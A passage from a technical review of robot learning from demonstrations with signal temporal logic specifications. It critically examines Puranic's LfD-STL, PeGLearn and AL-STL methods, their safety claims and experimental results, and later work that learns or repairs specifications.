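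Some of the differences do matter for safety. On a stochastic 5×5 grid, MCE-IRL still gave an obstacle a positive reward after 300 demonstrations, while LfD-STL gave it a negative one. On the two-goal grid, MCE-IRL failed to recover the reward from 300 demonstrations, and some of the resulting policies visited only one goal. Puranic made this part of the comparison fairer by running MCE-IRL's reward through his own multi-goal procedure, but the reward then forced the robot to visit the goals in a particular order.

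The table's ratios support only the conclusion that a few written rules can replace a large number of demonstrations. They don't show that LfD-STL makes better use of the same information, and they leave out the work of writing the rules. *Learning from Demonstrations under Stochastic Temporal Logic Constraints*, by Kyriakis, Deshmukh and Bogdan, extends MCE-IRL to accept temporal logic requirements as well as demonstrations, so it would be a closer comparison for LfD-STL. Training on the specifications alone, as Balakrishnan and Deshmukh had done, would also help show what the three demonstrations add.

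### What does "safe" mean here?

Puranic defines the goal as a reward from which a suitable algorithm learns a policy that satisfies all the specifications. He adds in a footnote that the ideal procedure would involve verification, "but we just empirically check for consistencies". He checks by running the policy and scoring the resulting path, whereas formal verification would prove that no possible run breaks a rule.

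In a deterministic grid, a fixed policy always takes the same path from the same cell, so one run shows whether it is safe from that cell. The run shows nothing about other starting cells, although one of Puranic's own criticisms of demonstrations is that each covers only one starting position. In a stochastic world, even many runs give only an estimate. If a policy completed 100 trials without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

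Any such check also assumes that the formulas are right. Puranic warns that if they don't match the task, the robot will "learn to satisfy what the STL formula represents" instead. A missing rule can do as much harm as a wrong one. Suppose the car's driving area includes a lawn that no rule covers. A driver who cuts across the lawn arrives sooner than one who goes around it, so if both satisfy the other rules by equal margins, the demonstration that crosses the lawn gets a higher score. The program then rewards the states on the lawn, and the finished policy passes every check.

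### Can a program find the missing rules?

Several later projects try to learn the specifications themselves. Dreher and Asfour (2024), in *Learning Symbolic and Subsymbolic Temporal Task Constraints from Bimanual Human Demonstrations*, contrast their approach with Puranic's user-defined constraints. They record when each hand starts and finishes each action and model the time differences statistically. From these they derive typical delays and rules about order, such as one action having to come before or during another. They used the learned timing to coordinate the two arms of a humanoid robot. This helps with sequences and timing, but not with a lawn that no demonstrator happened to cross. It also doesn't settle whether the driver who stays two metres from the kerb is following a rule or a habit, since the two look the same in the demonstrations.

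Negative examples help a robot learn safe behaviour from fewer demonstrations, provided the recordings are reliable. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) learn linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas from acceptable and unacceptable recordings that may contain sensor errors. For each recording, their program considers all versions that differ from it by up to a set number of changes. It then searches for a short formula that fits at least one version of most recordings.

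The results show that using such formulas unchecked would be risky. In one test, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four settings, the program instead learned that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied. A controller that never turns on the air conditioning would satisfy the learned rule but break the true one whenever a room is hot and occupied. In another test, the true rule was that an event must never happen, but the learned formula only required that it not happen at the first step. For a robot, the same error would turn "never hit an obstacle" into "do not start on an obstacle". Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the formulas were still generally closer to the true rules than those from the older method used for comparison.

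Asking the user questions works better, at least in simulation. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the user writes no formulas and only judges whether particular sequences of events are acceptable. The program keeps a list of all formulas, up to a certain size, that fit the answers so far. It picks two that disagree about some sequence and asks the user about that sequence, so every answer eliminates at least one formula. When the program continued until it could find no sequence on which the remaining formulas disagreed, it found a formula equivalent to the target in every run, for all 36 targets. This took an average of 16.2 answers when any sequence was allowed and 12.5 in four simulated environments.

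Such a program could test a formula that a user of LfD-STL had already written, by showing behaviour that satisfies either that formula or a close alternative, but not both. But the teacher in these experiments was a program that never made mistakes, and the learner knew the approximate size of the right formula. When the learner used wrong advice to exclude candidates, the success rate fell to between 54% and 74%. The formulas also consist of true-or-false events, so somebody would still have to choose a threshold such as the car's 3 units. And if the list of events doesn't include driving on the lawn, the learner can't discover a rule about it by asking questions.

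Roy and Huang also tested how well random trials expose a wrong formula. A less thorough variant of their learner, which compared only three rivals at a time and could stop too early, chose a wrong formula in 135 runs in the simulated environments. Sixty random trials per formula exposed 3 of these errors, and 300 trials exposed 21. The formulas that passed differed from the true rule in at most 0.2% of random runs. But training a robot to satisfy such a formula does not make it behave randomly, and may steer it towards the cases in which the formula is wrong.

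## Can the priorities be learned, and can the robot do better than its teachers?

Even with the right formulas, a user of LfD-STL still has to rank them, which is hard when there are many. *Learning Performance Graphs From Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) introduced PeGLearn (Performance-Graph Learning) to remove this step. PeGLearn derives the graph of priorities, now called the performance graph, from the demonstrations' scores. The later method, AL-STL, keeps updating the reward with the robot's own best attempts, so that the robot can improve on what its teachers did.

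### Priorities from scores

PeGLearn first builds a separate graph for each demonstration. It sorts the demonstration's rescaled robustness scores and draws an arrow from one specification to another if the first scored higher by at least a threshold, ε. The arrow's weight is the difference between the two scores. The threshold keeps nearly equal scores, such as 1.0 and 0.99, from counting as a preference.

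The program then averages each arrow's weight over all demonstrations, counting a missing arrow as zero. If this leaves arrows in both directions between two specifications, it subtracts the smaller weight from the larger and keeps the stronger arrow, provided the difference is at least ε. It then computes the specifications' weights from the finished graph by counting ancestors, as before.

In the earlier example, demonstrations A and B both scored 0.8 for reaching the goal and 0.2 for being quick, but A scored 0.5 for avoiding obstacles and B scored −0.8. With ε = 0.1, PeGLearn would compute the following arrows.

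| Arrow | A | B | Average | After cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal → obstacles | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Goal → quick | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Obstacles → quick | 0.3 | none | 0.15 | removed |
| Quick → obstacles | none | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The learned order is goal first, speed second and obstacles last. Apart from the effect of the threshold, each final arrow's weight is the difference between two average scores (here 0.8, 0.2 and −0.15), so PeGLearn essentially ranks the specifications by how well the demonstrators met them on average. Arrows weighted this way cannot form a loop, and the small discrepancies from the threshold are never enough to create one when every arrow weighs at least ε.

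### Does a high score mean high importance?

PeGLearn assumes that the demonstrators' performance reflects their intentions. But a driver who squeezes past a parked car gets a low score for avoiding obstacles, however much they want to avoid a crash. A rule that is easy to follow gets a high score even if nobody cares about it.

In the example, the mistake changes B's score from negative under the user's order to about +0.51, because the learned order gives the goal the largest weight and obstacles the smallest. That score goes to the obstacle cell, where B broke the rule, so the robot now gets about as much reward for entering that cell as for entering the second cell of A's safe path. The published algorithm doesn't keep hard specifications at the top of the graph. A user could prevent this error by fixing the hard specifications above the soft ones and letting PeGLearn order only the soft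 ones.

Puranic and colleagues prove that if one demonstration scores at least as high as another on every specification, its total score is at least as high too. The proof needs only non-negative weights, so the theorem would hold even if those weights were chosen at random. It also holds for A and B, since A still outranks B. It doesn't cover two demonstrations that are each better on a different specification, which is when priorities matter.

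### Tests of the learned graph

Puranic and colleagues report in their supplement that, on grids where 20% of moves failed, policies trained with learned graphs succeeded in 80% of 100 trials, compared with 81% for policies trained with user-drawn graphs. The learned graph again produced a plausible reward map for the earlier driving task, with the same eight demonstrations.

In a harder test, a simulated MiR100, an industrial mobile robot, had to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles. The simulator placed the robot, goal and obstacles at random in each episode. The robot's state had 20 dimensions, including 16 distance readings from a laser scanner. Puranic and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on an expert's reward function and recorded 30 demonstrations from it at different stages of training. Half of the demonstrations ended in a collision or ran out of time.

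They then trained new agents on the PeGLearn reward and on the expert's reward, using two standard learning algorithms. With PPO, the success rates over 100 trials were 79% for the PeGLearn reward and 81% for the expert's. With D4PG, they were 90% and 93%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the learned reward worked about as well as the expert's. Agents trained on it also succeeded much more often than the demonstrations, which had a 50% success rate.

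But the expert's reward had already shaped the demonstrations, so the learned reward did not replace the expert's work. The learned priorities were also not compared with a hand-drawn graph or with equal weights, so it is unclear whether they contributed anything. The printed obstacle rule requires every measured distance to stay above zero. Distances cannot be negative, so even a collision would score zero, which counts as satisfying the rule. The software may have used a safety margin instead.

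### Do people agree with the ranking?

In a user study, 146 people, with an average of 22 years of driving experience, watched videos of one of the authors driving in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. Each participant watched one of three batches of five videos and rated how well the driver kept to the lane centre, obeyed the speed limit and kept a safe distance from the car in front. Puranic and colleagues compared the order of the three rules based on these ratings with PeGLearn's.

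The researchers measured mismatch as the share of the three rules that two orderings ranked differently. The average mismatch with the participants was 0.475 for PeGLearn, 0.660 for random orderings and 0.724 for a method that combined clustering with a classifier. PeGLearn's advantage over both was statistically significant. Still, PeGLearn averaged about 1.4 of the three rules ranked differently from a participant, compared with about 2 for a random ordering. The clustering method was a weak competitor because it did worse than chance.

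The video ratings also measure performance rather than importance. The survey did ask participants how they would prioritise the rules if they were driving, but Puranic and colleagues report no separate result for that question.

A rule can come first merely because the driver broke the others. The graph for the second batch, for example, ranks safe distance first, then the speed limit, then lane keeping. By the printed formula, the safe-distance score can never exceed zero, because the simulator only reports whether a car is too close. Safe distance could therefore outrank the other two rules only if the driver broke each of them in at least one video.

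PeGLearn also accepts human ratings, for tasks that are too hard to describe in STL. Puranic and colleagues tried this on JIGSAWS, a data set of eight surgeons performing knot-tying, needle-passing and suturing with a surgical robot. An expert surgeon had rated them from 1 to 5 on six criteria. PeGLearn built one graph each for experts, intermediates and novices, so each graph depends on very few people.

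In the knot-tying graphs, experts rated higher on overall performance than on respect for tissue, compared with intermediates. Puranic and colleagues suggest that experts often perform several operations in a row and so optimise for overall performance and flow, while trainees concentrate on quality. This ordering is a reasonable description of the surgeons' strengths, but using it to set a robot's priorities would make gentleness less important because experts scored lower on it. Puranic and colleagues did not train a robot on these graphs.

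### Learning from the robot's own attempts

The reward in LfD-STL is fixed before training starts, so it cannot improve when the robot discovers something better than the demonstrations. AL-STL, which Puranic and colleagues describe as a form of apprenticeship learning, repeats the following cycle:

1. A buffer called the frontier holds the best attempts so far. At first it contains the demonstrations.
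2. PeGLearn computes a performance graph from the frontier, and LfD-STL turns it into a reward.
3. The robot trains on this reward, plus a bonus described below.
4. The new policy makes several attempts, which go into a second buffer.
5. If the new attempts are better on average than the frontier, the program merges the buffers and keeps only the attempts that beat the frontier's old average.

The program can also compare the buffers by their best or worst attempts instead of their averages. It stops after a set number of cycles or when the frontier no longer improves.

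The bonus, which also measures how good an attempt is, is called the performance-graph advantage:

PGA = (sum of the robustness scores) − λ × (sum of the differences between every pair of scores)

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and the second term favours balanced attempts. In the paper's example, two attempts have the scores [3, 0, 1] and [2, 1, 1], which both add up to 4. The pairwise differences between scores total 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for the first attempt and 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for the second. With λ = 0.5, the first attempt has a PGA of 4 − 3 = 1 and the second has 4 − 1 = 3, so the more balanced attempt ranks higher.

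Puranic and colleagues also explain why minimising the differences alone would be a mistake. The robot would then prefer [−1, −1, −1], which violates everything equally, to [−1, 2, −1], which satisfies one specification. The combined formula, which they present as the solution, works only if λ is small enough. The first attempt has a PGA of −3 and the second has 0 − 6λ, so they tie at λ = 0.5, and above that the attempt that violates everything scores higher.

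The reason becomes clear when the formula for three specifications is rearranged:

PGA = (1 − 2λ) × highest score + middle score + (1 + 2λ) × lowest score

With three specifications, the highest score counts negatively when λ is above 0.5, so the robot is penalized for getting better at what it already does best. With n specifications, this happens when λ is above 1/(n − 1). It never happens with two specifications, so Puranic and colleagues avoided the problem when they used λ = 0.9 for their two-specification tasks.

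A small λ has the opposite problem, because it lets good scores make up for a safety violation. Demonstration C from the earlier example broke the obstacle rule slightly and scored −0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so its PGA is 1.6 − 2.2λ. A cautious attempt that scores 0.1 on all three specifications has a PGA of 0.3, so C ranks higher unless λ is above about 0.59. But a λ that large can already penalise improvement. No value of λ avoids both problems, because the formula treats hard and soft specifications the same way.

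The performance graph loses this distinction too. An ideal attempt would get the maximum score on every specification, and with no differences between scores, the graph would have no arrows and all the weights would be equal. Puranic and colleagues treat equal weights as a sign of success, and on FrozenLake all three weights converged to 1/3. Equal weights do no harm when the robot can fully satisfy every specification, but they give safety no priority over speed when the two conflict.

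### What does the improvement proof cover?

Puranic and colleagues prove that the frontier's average PGA rises if the new attempts have a higher average PGA than the frontier and the program keeps only attempts above the frontier's old average. This is narrower than their stated result, that the algorithm "improves the policy and reward in each cycle", provided that the robot keeps exploring.

This is true of the stored attempts, but a policy can produce a few good attempts by luck and do worse afterwards. The proof shows what happens to the buffer if the next policy beats the frontier, but not that it will. A higher average PGA also doesn't guarantee fewer safety violations, as the comparison with C illustrates. In most of the experiments, each buffer held only five attempts, and the program replaced the whole frontier with the new attempts instead of merging the two.

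### From five demonstrations

The main experiments used simulated robot arms, with five demonstrations per task. Puranic later added two tasks in which the robot had to limit its entry into hazardous areas. Each test success rate comes from 100 trials, except for the reaching results, which are averages over repeated training runs.

| Task | λ | Training steps | Success | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
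| Reaching a target with an arm | 0.9 | 200,000 | over 99% | not applicable |
| Reaching a surgical needle | 0.9 | 250,000 | over 99% | not applicable |
| Placing a cube | 0.9 | 10 million | 96% | not applicable |
| Opening a door | 0.3 | 5 million | 100% | not applicable |
| Driving among hazards | 0.5 | 5 million | 98% | 28% |
| Closing a cabinet drawer | 0.5 | 10 million | 100% | 19% |

The robot outperformed its teachers in some tasks. Only three of the five door demonstrations and four of the five cube demonstrations succeeded. The cube specifications cover only the cube's final position and the time limit, yet the robot learned to lift the cube when the target was in the air and to push it when the target was on the table. Puranic and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations may not have included all of this behaviour.

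The teachers were again reinforcement learning agents trained on an expert's reward, not people. Puranic and colleagues don't report results on the same tasks with the reward held fixed or without the PGA bonus, so the improvement could come from millions of steps of ordinary trial and error rather than from the new cycle.

They compare their five demonstrations with 16 to 100 for other methods, but took those figures from other papers. The figure of 16 for the cube and the door is the top of the range for OPIRL, which used 4 to 16 demonstrations and opened the door with as few as 4, although its training was less stable. Such counts also depend heavily on the set-up. In the AL-STL experiments, MCE-IRL needed 50 demonstrations on the small FrozenLake map and 300 on the large one, well under half the numbers in Puranic's earlier comparison.

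The two added tasks are the most direct test of safety. In the first, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among eight hazards, all placed at random, and crossing a hazard carried a cost of 1. It reached the goal in 98% of trials, with a mean cost of 28% (29% in the dissertation's summary table). Puranic doesn't define the percentage, but any cost above zero means the robot sometimes entered a hazard. In the second task, an arm on a mobile base closed the drawer every time but sometimes entered the risk zone.

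Puranic notes that random placement may make some hazards unavoidable, and that policies trained on expert rewards had similar costs. That is a respectable result for so few demonstrations, but the specification required the robot to *always* keep the cost below 1. Puranic writes of the earlier methods that a reward with safety in its specifications can "guarantee that the RL agent will not learn bad/undesirable behaviors", but the results for their successor do not support such a guarantee.

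### Later rewards based on temporal logic

AL-STL appeared at the robotics conference IROS in 2024, according to the computer science bibliography DBLP. Puranic has since moved to the University of Maryland, where he works on repairing bad demonstrations instead of penalising them. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026), Puranic, Baras and colleagues write the task as a temporal behaviour tree, which extends STL with nodes for doing tasks in sequence, completing at least M of several tasks, or falling back on an alternative.

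When a demonstration violates the tree, an optimiser looks for the path closest to the original that satisfies the tree and that the robot could follow. Finding the best repair is computationally hard, so the program usually makes the difficult choices first, such as which two of three goals to visit and when, and then solves the simpler problem that remains.

The reward then encourages the robot to stay near the repaired paths through potential-based shaping, with a potential that is high near a repaired path and drops when the robot strays too far from all of them. This avoids two weaknesses of LfD-STL, in which a violating state could earn a positive score as part of a bad demonstration and the shaping term could reward loitering. The repair needs an approximate model of how the robot moves, but the reward does not. Puranic and colleagues report that, in simulated navigation tasks with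 one or several robots, the method matched or beat expert-designed rewards, with significantly lower obstacle costs.

Other researchers have worked on tasks whose stages must happen in a certain order or at certain times. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines STL with reward machines, which are automata that change the reward according to the task's current stage. *TGPO* (2025) divides an STL formula into constraints that must always hold and subgoals with deadlines. One part of the system proposes a time for each subgoal. A policy takes these times as input and learns to reach the subgoals in turn, with rewards at each stage. When the robot carries out the task, the system samples several sets of times and chooses the most promising one.
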